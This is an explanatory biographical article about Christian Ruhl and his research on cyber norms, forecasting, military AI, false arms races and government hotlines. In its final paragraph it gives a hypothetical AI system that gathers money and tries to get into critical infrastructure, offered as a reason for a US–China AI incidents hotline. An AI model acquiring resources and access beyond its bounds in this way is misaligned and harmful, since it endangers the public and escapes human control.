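# Christian Ruhl: from international relations to global catastrophic risk at Founders Pledge

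## Education, posts held and current role

Christian Ruhl is a researcher and grantmaker who works on global catastrophic risk. Since June 2025 he has worked on biosecurity (preventing outbreaks of dangerous pathogens and preparing for those that still occur) at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. His title is Associate Program Officer, Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness, according to Coefficient Giving's staff biography, *Christian Ruhl*.

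He came to biosecurity indirectly. He studied the history of science and international relations at Cambridge, then coordinated a research theme at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank. He then spent about three and a half years at Founders Pledge, a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, pledge part of their proceeds to good causes. There he wrote on nuclear war, military AI and pandemics, and managed a grantmaking fund.

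A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm to people across the world, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The definition includes no exact death toll, but in his pandemic report for Founders Pledge, Ruhl warned that new biological threats, especially engineered pathogens, could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people and bring down modern civilization.

The term "global catastrophic risk" overlaps with "existential risk", which usually means a risk of human extinction or of some permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is the broader term. It would cover a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild, which would not count as an existential catastrophe. Ruhl explained why he prefers the broader term in *AMA* ("ask me anything", 2023), by Lizka and christian.r (Ruhl's user name), a question-and-answer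 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Using nuclear war as his example, he wrote that one can skip the argument over whether a nuclear winter would end the species, because the war would be a disaster for people alive now, through deaths, grief, economic damage and radiation. He added that it might also make later existential dangers worse, for instance if a state that had used up its nuclear arsenal in a long war began to consider bioweapons.

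A reader of the thread pointed out to Ruhl that research on these risks prevents deaths only if someone raises awareness or money for advocacy, the advocates persuade policymakers, the policymakers act differently, and the risk falls as a result. Any of these steps can fail, and funders have almost no way to check along the way whether their money did any good. Ruhl agreed that this was "definitely difficult", but replied that risk-tolerant work in global health has the same trouble, and that evaluators should compare GCR projects with one another instead of trying to measure the absolute effect of each. That is a sensible way to choose between grants, but it doesn't really answer the objection, because even the top project in a correct ranking may achieve nothing.

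### Education and the Guatemala excavation

Ruhl received his BA in 2017 from Williams College, a liberal arts college in Massachusetts, according to his Founders Pledge staff biography. None of his three employers says what he studied there.

From Williams, Ruhl went to Cambridge on a Dr. Herchel Smith Fellowship. Williams gives these fellowships to graduating seniors for further study at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, and chose seven winners in the year before Ruhl graduated (Williams College, 2016). The fellowship pays for two years, according to *Class of 2022 Prizes and Fellowships* in The Williams Record, the student newspaper. Ruhl used his to take two MPhils, master's degrees that usually last a year or less at Cambridge. His biographies don't date the degrees, but two of them would have kept him there until about the summer of 2019, when he started at Penn.

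One MPhil was in history and philosophy of science, the study of how the sciences developed and what justifies their claims. The other was in international relations and politics, though Ruhl has called the course "Politics and International Studies", which is the name of the Cambridge department. Most of his later writing would deal with security questions, although neither degree was in security studies.

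His dissertations were on early modern submarines and Cold War nuclear strategy. Founders Pledge doesn't say which degree each was for, but the submarine dissertation was presumably for the history of science, since underwater craft in the early modern period (roughly 1500 to 1800) were mostly designs on paper, with a few demonstrations. The nuclear dissertation is clearly related to his later work. The submarine dissertation may not have been about military technology, as the biography gives only its topic.

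In *AMA*, Ruhl wrote that he first became interested in civilizational collapse and global catastrophic risks while working on a Maya archaeological excavation in Guatemala. People left many of the great Maya cities of the southern lowlands in the eighth to tenth centuries, a case that scholars of collapse often study. On his Founders Pledge page, he added that he had wanted to be an archaeologist as a child and that he spent three months at the dig, which was at a Maya city. He gave neither the year nor the name of the site, so it's unclear whether the dig came before, during or after his time at Williams. Ruhl is the only source for this story, though there's no particular reason to doubt it.

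### Perry World House, 2019 to 2021

Perry World House opened on the Penn campus in 2016 to connect academic research with people who make foreign policy. It hosts visiting officials and scholars, runs workshops and public events, and has a fellowship program in which undergraduates spend a year on a policy project. In Ruhl's time it organized its research under two themes. One covered cities, migration and demography. The other was "The Future of the Global Order: Power, Technology, and Governance", and Ruhl worked on that one for his whole stay. (He has since described the name as "ominous-sounding".)

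On 24 July 2019, Perry World House (2019) announced Ruhl's arrival as Program Associate for Global Order. He was to coordinate "programming and inquiry" for the theme, so the job was partly event planning and partly research. It also named the political scientist Michael Horowitz as interim director for the year. Horowitz had helped to shape the Global Order theme from the start and studied how emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence affect world politics, so Ruhl was joining a program that already treated technology as a question of international security.

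In the autumn of that first year, Perry World House held a colloquium on how advances in AI were "rewiring the world". In March 2020 it closed its building and moved everything online as COVID-19 spread. Nearly 6,000 people watched its events that spring. It also set up a working group of Penn faculty and visiting fellows on how the pandemic would change world politics and power.

Ruhl became Program Manager for Global Order during this period. He was still a program associate when he wrote a paper on international norms for cyberspace with colleagues from Perry World House and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, in *Cyberspace and Geopolitics*). The staff list in Perry World House's 2019–2020 annual report gives his new title (Perry World House, 2020). That report mentions Horowitz's appointment as permanent director in July 2020 and describes the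 US presidential election that November as upcoming, so Ruhl was promoted no later than the autumn of 2020.

Ruhl left Perry World House for Founders Pledge in the autumn of 2021. *Navigating the World* (2022), Perry World House's annual report for 2021–2022, lists Thomas J. Shattuck as Global Order Program Manager. It also names Open Philanthropy as a funder of Perry World House's research on geopolitical forecasting, a subject Ruhl had worked on there. Open Philanthropy was therefore in contact with his old program about three years before it hired him, but this is no evidence that the contact led to his hiring.

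### Founders Pledge, 2021 to 2025

Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to make a legally binding promise to give away part of what they make, typically when they sell a company. Its researchers advise them on where the money would do the most good, and cover global health, animal welfare, climate and catastrophic risks. Ruhl had been writing mainly for officials and academics at a university think tank. After the move, he was also writing for donors, who need to know what to fund and how the options compare.

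He started in November 2021 and held at least three titles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made dangers, described him as an Applied Researcher and manager of the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (the GCR Fund), which pools donations and makes grants. Founders Pledge launched that fund in October 2022, so he was presumably still an Applied Researcher then. By 26 September 2023, the date of the question-and-answer thread, he was a senior researcher. He later became Global Catastrophic Risks Lead, but no public biography gives the date.

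Ruhl probably took charge of the fund early and became GCR Lead well afterwards. The Bulletin's note shows that he managed the fund while he was still an Applied Researcher. Coefficient Giving's account, in which he was "first" a researcher and "later" both GCR Lead and fund manager, makes it sound as though he took on the last two roles together.

In *AMA*, Ruhl said he does his research by reading a lot, interviewing many people who know more about the problem than he does, asking them whom to talk to next, and then writing a lot. Social scientists call this way of finding interviewees snowball sampling. It is a quick way to learn about a small field where much of the knowledge is unwritten. Its known weakness is that experts tend to recommend people they agree with, and Ruhl complained in the same thread that the large nuclear funders were too alike in their views.

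In September 2023 he was already working on biosecurity. He was finishing a guide for philanthropists on pandemic preparedness and, with his colleague Rosie Bettle, looking into germicidal ultraviolet light, which kills airborne pathogens. He was also working on a report on great-power competition with Stephen Clare. He was urging donors to give more to nuclear security, but said he wouldn't argue for giving it more than biosecurity or the risks from transformative technologies. So his later move into biosecurity looks more like a choice among subjects he was already working on than a change of mind.

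### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, since June 2025

Ruhl joined Open Philanthropy in June 2025. The organization funds many causes. It supported late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine and was the earliest major funder of the American movement to build more housing. According to a 2026 job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, its global catastrophic risk division has two sides, one for advanced AI and one for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and expects to make around $1 billion in grants that year.

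Ruhl works on the biosecurity side, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie heads. Snyder-Beattie directs more than $200 million in grantmaking, according to Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, and was once director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied large-scale risks.

Ruhl's first title was Senior Program Associate, Biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl* still listed on 14 November 2025. Four days later, the staff page under the organization's new name, Coefficient Giving, listed him as Associate Program Officer, with an otherwise almost identical biography. Neither version explains the change, which may reflect a promotion or a revision of the organization's job titles when it changed its name.

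### Conflicting staff pages

Ruhl has left Founders Pledge, but anyone who looks him up in late 2026 may well think he still works there. Founders Pledge has left his biography online in the present tense. *Christian Ruhl*, a contributor page at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes him as a senior researcher who manages the GCR Fund. His own profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name christian.r, also describes him this way in part.

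| Page | As it stood in | Job listed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 14 November 2025 | Senior Program Associate, Biosecurity |
| Coefficient Giving | 18 November 2025 | Associate Program Officer, Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness |
| christian.r | December 2025 | Senior Researcher, Founders Pledge |
| Lawfare | 2 August 2026 | Senior researcher, Founders Pledge |
| Founders Pledge | 21 November 2026 | Global Catastrophic Risks Lead |

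Choosing the role with the most recent date would give the wrong answer. The date shows only that a page was still online that day, and nobody has to update a former colleague's biography or an author's note. The bottom three rows also disagree. Two list Ruhl as a senior researcher, a title he held in 2023, and the third lists the post he was later promoted to, as one would expect if people wrote the entries at different times and didn't update them.

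Coefficient Giving's page is better evidence because it comes from his employer, gives the month he started, and puts his Founders Pledge job in the past ("Previously, Christian worked at Founders Pledge"), which rules out his holding both jobs at once. Founders Pledge's biography doesn't really contradict this, since it stops before June 2025 and doesn't mention Coefficient Giving.

The latest direct evidence for his present post is from 18 November 2025, a little over a year before December 2026, so he may have been promoted or left since then. The three later pages don't settle this, because they all list jobs at Founders Pledge, which he had left by June 2025.

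## Work at Perry World House on cyber norms and forecasting

The Global Order program at Perry World House brought officials and scholars together in closed workshops and published reports on the discussions. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it. This rule makes it easier for a serving official to admit that a policy is failing, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether an opinion came from a veteran diplomat or a company with a commercial interest.

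Perry World House's *2019 Global Order Colloquium Report* (2020) drew on two days of discussions at its colloquium on AI and on a survey of participants. Ruhl probably helped organize the event as part of his job, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of the report. His papers from these years are about rules for behavior in cyberspace and forecasting.

### Cyber norms

A cyber norm is a shared expectation about how states, companies or others should behave online, for example that no state should damage another's power grid in peacetime. Most such norms are voluntary. Interest in them grew as cyberattacks did more damage. The White House estimated that one piece of malware, NotPetya, cost $10 billion. By 2019 many bodies were drafting norms, and some people worried that these efforts were interfering with one another.

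On 29 October 2019, Perry World House and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, invited about three dozen people from governments, companies, universities and other organizations to a one-day discussion of cyber norms. Ruhl wrote up the discussion with Duncan Hollis, a law professor, and Wyatt Hoffman and Tim Maurer of Carnegie. They compared four of the bodies, or "processes", working on these norms.

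| Process | Who takes part | Results by early 2020 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) | Experts from 25 states, in closed meetings that decide by consensus | Agreement in 2013 that international law applies online; eleven voluntary norms in 2015 | No agreement in 2017 |
| UN Open-Ended Working Group | Any UN member state | Almost 100 states in its first discussions | A Russian proposal that may compete with the American-backed GGE |
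| Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace | 26 experts acting as individuals | Eight norms, including protection of the internet's "public core" | No formal authority |
| Paris Call | Governments, companies and civil society groups that sign nine principles | More than 1,000 signatories, including 76 countries | No signature from the United States, China, Russia or India |

The participants mostly thought this fragmentation was useful. Small closed groups can negotiate what a norm should be, and open calls for signatures can spread norms that already exist. If one set of talks stalls, the others can continue. Norms also move between processes. The Global Commission adopted some from the GGE, and the Paris Call adopted some from both. Willing states can also start without the great powers, which may adjust their behavior later. Ruhl and colleagues gave the example of the US policy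 of not using antipersonnel land mines outside the Korean Peninsula, but this was a poor choice because the Trump administration had cancelled the policy a few weeks before the paper came out.

They accepted fragmentation only for now. Poorer countries often can't afford to send people to so many meetings, so universal norms may require fewer processes.

The paper's case is reasonable, but the workshop participants were unlikely to reach the opposite conclusion. Some of them worked in the processes they were judging. Microsoft, a main supporter of the Paris Call, paid for part of the workshop, and Hollis regularly consulted for the company. The funding and the consulting were disclosed. Later events partly support the paper's case. Both UN groups agreed on reports in 2021, so the rivalry between them didn't stop either one. But the GGE still had 25 members, which weakens the paper's suggestion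 that it had failed in 2017 partly because it had grown too large.

Ruhl and colleagues were less hopeful about whether norms change what states do. They named four weaknesses:

- Cyberattacks are cheap, so a norm has to restrain companies and proxy groups as well as governments.
- States hide their operations, which makes it hard to tell a norm that they follow from one that they merely endorse.
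- The great powers disagree about basic ideas such as sovereignty online.
- States gain little by complying and rarely suffer for cheating.

In 2015, the UN Group of Governmental Experts agreed that states shouldn't damage critical infrastructure. Russia reportedly attacked Ukrainian infrastructure afterward, but this isn't a clear violation, because Russia denied involvement and the norm covers only peacetime.

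The paper ends with four recommendations: measure how closely states' behavior matches particular norms, build a shared database of the processes, study which rewards and penalties would make states comply, and press the great powers to use their power responsibly. The first three are research projects that would help with the secrecy and perhaps with the incentives. The fourth addresses what may be the hardest problem, but the paper gives the great powers little reason to listen. Some participants thought only a "cyber Hiroshima" would change those powers' minds.

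### *Keeping Score* and the case for numerical forecasts

In February 2021 Perry World House published *Keeping Score*, a white paper by Michael Horowitz, Julia Ciocca, Lauren Kahn and Ruhl. It urged the US government to adopt crowdsourced forecasting, which combines many people's numerical probabilities that a clearly defined event will happen by a given date. People err in different directions, so some of their errors cancel out.

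That May, the same four people wrote a shorter version for Lawfare, *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021). It uses the Bay of Pigs to show what can go wrong when people state probabilities in words instead of numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. President Kennedy received a report that described this as "a fair chance", which he took as a favorable rating.

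American intelligence agencies have since tied such words to probability ranges, but the ranges are wide. "Likely" covers anything from 55 to 80 percent, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), a sequel that Perry World House published after Ruhl left.

Suppose that two analysts both call an event likely, but one means 80 percent and the other 55. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows what the difference is worth. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

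$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the bolder analyst scores $(0.80 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ and the more cautious one $(0.55 - 1)^2 \approx 0.20$. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.64 and about 0.30. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. One question proves very little, but an average over hundreds shows who forecasts well. Analysts also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. An analyst who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

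The main evidence that crowds do well on such scores comes from a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. From 2011, research teams competed to forecast world events. Horowitz's *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3* reports about 100 to 150 questions a year. The Good Judgment Project, a team led from Penn, won the tournament. It also beat the government's classified prediction market by 25 to 30 percent, a figure that Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen took from an interview with Philip Tetlock, one of the Penn researchers behind the project. The Penn forecasters had only public information, although they were compared with traders who had top-secret clearances.

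That result is striking, but Horowitz was not a neutral judge of it, because he had been an investigator on the project, as the Lawfare article discloses. It also isn't clear what produced the margin. The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters, picked out the best of them and combined their answers statistically, while the people with clearances traded voluntarily in a market. So the comparison can't separate the effect of the crowd from the effects of training and selection, and it doesn't show how the crowd compares with finished intelligence reports.

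*Keeping Score* gives three main reasons why the agencies dropped a method that seemed to work, and the 2022 sequel repeats them. Some programs advanced the science without anyone deciding who would use the forecasts. Officials couldn't see the benefits of a forecasting system as easily as those of a stealth aircraft. And many government research projects fail in the gap between a successful experiment and a permanent budget, which defense officials call the "valley of death". The Lawfare version adds that some experts feared for their careers or their place in the hierarchy.

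Ciocca and colleagues also wrote in Lawfare that nearly all of the programs launched between 2008 and 2018 ended during the Trump years. But the list in the 2022 sequel shows that at least four, including the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, had ended by 2016, when Obama was still president. Their timing fits the "valley of death" explanation better than a change of administration.

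Ruhl and his coauthors recommended that a new forecasting system use prediction polls rather than prediction markets. In a market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. In a poll, each person enters a probability and the platform combines the answers. Research that built on the tournament found that polls can be more accurate than markets, contrary to what many economists expect. One reason is that a market can reward a trader for good timing as well as good judgment. Polls are also easier to explain to officials. Markets had a political problem too, since the Pentagon's research agency had to shut one down in 2003 after an outcry over betting on national security.

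The paper also called for classified and unclassified platforms, preferably based in the intelligence agencies, and for analysts to put explicit probabilities in their reports.

They didn't expect forecasts to replace other methods. In September 2019, for example, the US Naval War College ran a war game about a respiratory epidemic in cities. It identified important decisions that leaders would face but gave no probability of such an epidemic. A forecasting platform can provide that probability but doesn't describe what the crisis would be like. They also warned that the change would be slow and that officials who felt threatened by scorekeeping would resist it.

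Open Philanthropy was already paying for part of this work, more than four years before it hired Ruhl.

### The 2021 colloquium and the new intelligence tool

In September 2021, shortly before Ruhl left, Perry World House held a two-day colloquium on forecasting, with closed panels on the economy, national security and global health. Ruhl co-wrote the report, *How to See the Future* (Moore, Rosen and Ruhl, 2021), which described a disagreement that *Keeping Score* had not really addressed. Several of the health experts thought that their forecasts were already accurate enough and that the problem was getting anyone to act on them.

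One participant, Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, told a story from 1976 about officials who kept asking doctors how likely a major pandemic was. One doctor answered something like "somewhere between zero and a hundred". An official took this to mean 50-50, which was much higher than any of the doctors privately believed. A specific estimate would have helped if the doctors had been willing to give one.

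Before the event, Perry World House asked the panelists for some forecasts of their own. The five-year questions came due in September 2026.

| Event | Average forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another global pandemic within five years, including a resurgence of COVID-19 | 57% | Disputable |
| A state uses anti-satellite weapons against another state's space assets within five years | 39% | Depends on whether hacking and jamming count |
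| Joe Biden begins a second term in January 2025 | 39% | Did not happen |
| A US–China military confrontation kills at least one person within five years | 38% | No publicly known case |
| NATO invokes Article 5, its mutual defense clause, over a cyberattack within five years | 22% | No publicly known case |
| The largest emitters are on track for their Paris climate targets in five years | 22% | Depends on the meaning of "on track" |
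| By 2030, emissions fall enough to keep warming below 1.5°C | 18% | Still open |

Three of the seven questions have fairly clear answers, all of them no. The average forecasts had Brier scores of about 0.15 for Biden, 0.15 for the US–China clash and 0.05 for Article 5, all better than the 0.25 for a coin flip. Three questions are far too few to judge the panelists by, or to conclude that they were too gloomy about China. Even if all three probabilities had been exactly right, and the events independent, there would have been about a 30 percent chance that none of them would happen.

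The other questions show how much the wording matters. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 spread around the world within months of the survey. This was certainly a resurgence, but it's unclear whether it counted as "another" pandemic, because the first hadn't ended. A forecasting tournament would have had to settle this before anyone answered.

At the colloquium, Morgan Muir, a senior US intelligence official, announced that the intelligence agencies were building a new crowdsourced forecasting tool. The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the US government, had also created a post for forecasting. The first part of the project, INFER-Public, opened to researchers, students and other members of the public in February 2022. The University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory ran it with the company Cultivate Labs. Its first questions were mainly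 about science and technology, including AI and quantum computing. As of June 2022, two more platforms, for government staff, were due later that year, according to Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen.

*Keeping Score* had called for something very like this seven months before Muir spoke, as Moore and colleagues pointed out. The paper may have contributed to the decision, perhaps through Horowitz's contacts in government, but nobody has shown that it did. Muir credited lessons from past years and the academic literature in general. Other organizations had also been asking for such a platform, Britain had already launched one for its own officials in 2020, and INFER-Public grew out of an earlier project at Georgetown University.

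### A better Doomsday Clock

After moving to Founders Pledge, Ruhl applied the same argument to global catastrophic risk. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ruhl (2022) asked in *How Policymakers Can Build a Better Doomsday Clock* how likely the war was to turn nuclear. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown, but nobody can convert seconds to midnight into a probability. Ruhl granted that the Clock was designed to raise public awareness, not to measure risk. He introduced the article on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Building a better doomsday clock*, which presented new forecasting techniques as important for understanding catastrophic risks.

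Probability forecasts are hardest to use for nuclear war. The 2021 Lawfare article argued that the word "unlikely" can't distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent chance. For nuclear war that difference matters enormously, but it barely affects the Brier score. Two people who forecast a 1 percent and a 2 percent chance of nuclear war each year would score 0.0001 and 0.0004 for every year of peace. Until a war happened, the lower forecast would score better every year, even if the higher one were correct. Forecasters can build a track record on more common events, such as missile tests or border clashes, but skill at forecasting those may not carry over to judging the chance of something that has never happened.

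## Reports on military AI, arms races and crisis hotlines

At Founders Pledge, Ruhl wrote several reports on how new technology and rivalry between states could lead to a war that neither side planned. The earliest is about military AI, including autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. He introduced it in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 May 2022.

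### How military AI could lead to war

Public debate about these weapons is mostly about "slaughterbots", small drones that hunt people down. In Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Ruhl argued that donors should worry more about how military AI affects the chance of great-power or nuclear war. Even systems that fire nothing themselves, such as software that warns of an attack or advises commanders, could raise that chance. He pointed to four dangers:

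- Machines speed up decisions. If one side's systems react in seconds, the other side has a reason to let its own do the same, and leaders lose the time to find out what has happened.
- Operators may trust a computer over their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer warning of American missiles. An officer with more faith in the system might have passed it on.
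- Complex systems have more accidents, especially when they meet an opponent's systems that nobody could test them against.
- Military competition may push states to use AI before it is safe. It could also weaken safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task as well as people can.

These dangers can combine. Suppose a drone malfunctions near a disputed island and fires on a ship. The other side's software classifies this as the start of an attack, its officers accept that classification, and its leaders think they have minutes to respond. If both states have nuclear weapons, a software fault could become a nuclear crisis before anyone has checked what happened.

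No war is known to have started this way, so the case rests mostly on reasoning and older false alarms, and nobody has measured how much military AI raises the chance of war. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unexpected escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar settings and weaker human oversight among the risks of AI-powered weapons.

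### A ban or confidence-building measures

Ruhl gave donors two principles for choosing what to fund. The first was to focus on strategic risks, including effects on nuclear stability. The second was to focus on the states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every country.

He therefore recommended research and confidence-building measures over a campaign for a legally binding ban. Confidence-building measures are steps short of a treaty, such as notifications or hotlines, that rival states take to lower the risk of unintended war. Ruhl thought these measures had a good record with militarily useful technologies. They also require less of governments, since a state can agree to report accidents without giving up a weapon it wants.

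Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, had argued for a ban in the 2020 piece *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. Aguirre argued that some of these weapons would be weapons of mass destruction, because one person could kill many people without an army. If a drone costs $100, half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Aguirre also saw a ban as practice for governing AGI, and as a fairly easy first case, because most AI researchers and much of the public dislike the weapons.

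Aguirre was just as worried about escalation as Ruhl. Suppose that a war fought by people would kill $D$ soldiers and carry a probability $p$ of nuclear escalation, which would kill $N$ people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves $D$ lives but raises the probability to $p'$. On average, the change costs lives if

$$(p' - p)N > D$$

If 50,000 soldiers' lives are at stake, and a billion lives in a nuclear war, then a 0.005 percentage point increase in the probability of nuclear war would cancel the benefit of saving the soldiers.

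This is a good argument for worrying about escalation, but it doesn't support the kind of ban the institute wanted, which mainly covered weapons that target people. Machines that fight other machines could also escalate a war, and so could early-warning software, which Aguirre left out of the discussion. Ruhl's approach covers these better, but a deal between Washington and Beijing does little about small states or terrorists who get cheap drones.

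Events since 2022 have mostly supported Ruhl's doubts about a ban. Years of talks in Geneva have produced no binding treaty. In November 2026 governments there decided to start drafting international rules but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, so a treaty might well leave out two of the states that matter most.

The best example of Ruhl's alternative is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It came from two key states and dealt with nuclear stability, as both of his principles recommend. But the two states gave up little by making it, and neither can easily check that the other is complying.

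Founders Pledge revisited the report in *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026). Ruhl had cited a forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, which resolved as "no". He had also cited Aguirre's $400 figure, and Founders Pledge wrote that Ukraine's drones were "almost there" at about $1,000 per Russian soldier killed. That is still two and a half times as much, and people steer many of those drones, so the comparison is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Metaculus forecasters now see a 75 percent chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035, a use that Ruhl's focus on great powers would do least to prevent.

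### False arms races

Two months after the weapons report, Ruhl and Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, published *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They warned that governments sometimes rush to build a weapon because they wrongly believe a rival is ahead.

In the late 1950s, American experts feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four intercontinental missiles, when the United States had about 40. The American buildup is one reason a president today may have only minutes to respond to a warning.

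The other example is the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared a Nazi bomb, but Germany had decided in June 1942 against a crash program. Ruhl and Belfield accepted that the scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew. The case therefore supports better intelligence, which Ruhl and Belfield called for, more than it supports restraint.

They thought AI was especially prone to such mistakes because software is hard to inspect and progress is easy to fake. They also dismissed some warnings about a Chinese lead, since the United States and its allies were ahead in chips, research and talent. The strongest public models in late 2026 still come from American companies, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The article was right about who was ahead, but a gap of months is small enough for a real race.

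The two examples are selective, because both are false alarms. Ruhl later described a more mixed case. After the United States renounced biological weapons, Soviet officials apparently suspected a trick and built the largest bioweapons program in history. The Soviets had misjudged their rival, as the article would predict. But the United States learned the program's full scale only after Soviet scientists defected, so states can also miss a real race. The article won the Bulletin's Leonard M. Rieser Award, as Belfield and Ruhl announced in *The Bulletin names Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl 2022 Leonard M. Rieser Award recipients* (2022).

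The longer report on great-power competition that Ruhl was writing with Stephen Clare in 2023 was published on 31 January 2024, according to Founders Pledge. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, co-published it. *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* examines seven effects of competition, grouped by whether they may make war more likely, make accidents more likely, or spread dangerous technologies. Clare and Ruhl were unsure how large these effects are and, in some cases, whether they raise or lower the risk. They still expected competition to be one of the biggest drivers of existential risk, and hoped to strengthen that claim. Their main doubt was whether donors could do much about it, because states have strong reasons to compete.

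### How hotlines work and fail

In January 2023 Ruhl posted *Call me, maybe?*, a short Founders Pledge study of hotlines between governments, which states can use to try to keep a crisis from becoming a war.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took so long that the Soviet leader answered one over public radio. The two governments opened a hotline the next year. It carried typed text rather than speech because live translation is prone to errors and a voice call can become heated. The early line was fragile, and in 1965 a Finnish farmer plowed through the cable.

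Leaders can use a hotline to clear up a misunderstanding before any fighting. If a war starts, they can use it to tell the other side that an attack is limited and to agree on how to end the war.

Ruhl found little evidence that hotlines work. Governments keep most hotline messages secret, but those from the 1967 Six-Day War are public. He classed 86 percent of them as attempts to manage the crisis and 5 percent as threats, with the rest mixed or unclear. These figures don't show whether the attempts succeeded, and historians disagree about whether one exchange that June calmed the crisis or made it worse. In other cases nobody seems to have used the hotline, as in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan.

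He thought new hotlines were a low priority, since the most dangerous pairs of states already have them and leaders now have many other ways to talk. In a nuclear war, however, those other ways might fail, and the existing hotlines might fail with them. Ruhl estimated the value of a sturdier line by assuming a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war and a 20 percent chance that such a war would escalate from a million deaths to a billion. If the line cut the chance of escalation to 19.98 percent, it would save about

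$$0.01 \times 0.0002 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

lives a year on average.

The estimate shows why a tiny effect could matter, but Ruhl chose the size of that effect for illustration. He also admitted that a hotline might raise the risk of escalation, because leaders who think they can limit a nuclear war may be more willing to start one. An equally small increase in risk would mean 2,000 more deaths a year. He suggested testing the question with war games in which some teams have a hotline and others don't. At $25,000 to $50,000 a game, about 200 games would cost no more than a $10 million engineering project. Running the games before paying for the engineering seems sensible, although people may behave differently in a real nuclear crisis.

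### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The Beijing–Washington hotline dates from 1998, and a line between the two militaries from 2008. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which had to land on Hainan Island. Chinese officials didn't answer American calls for 24 hours, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

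China's reluctance to use military hotlines has several explanations, most of them political problems that better equipment wouldn't solve. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese leaders decide through slow consultation, so two generals can't settle things by phone, and that they suspect Washington of using hotlines to escape the consequences of its own provocations. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, Chinese defense scholars also fear that a reliable way to calm a crisis would encourage an adversary to take more risks.

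The military line does sometimes help. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US officer, reportedly called to say that none was coming. But the two sides had no collision or shootdown to argue about then. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, Beijing rarely uses its crisis links during a crisis.

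Ruhl returned to the problem in June 2024 in *Beijing is unavailable to take your call*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He called for shared expectations about when to use hotlines, a faster dedicated channel, and joint work to make the equipment able to survive a war. In 2023 he had wanted donors to find out whether hotlines work before paying to strengthen them, but he now urged governments to do both at once, although the evidence was still thin.

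### A hotline for AI incidents

Three weeks earlier, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) had proposed extending the idea to AI. The two countries could build a new channel or agree to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. Ruhl also wanted an agreement modeled on a 1971 US–Soviet deal, in which each side promised to warn the other about nuclear accidents and some missile launches. An AI version could require notice of large training runs and new military systems.

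In one of his two examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that a third country's AI system is gathering money and trying to get into critical infrastructure, which might leave only minutes to respond.

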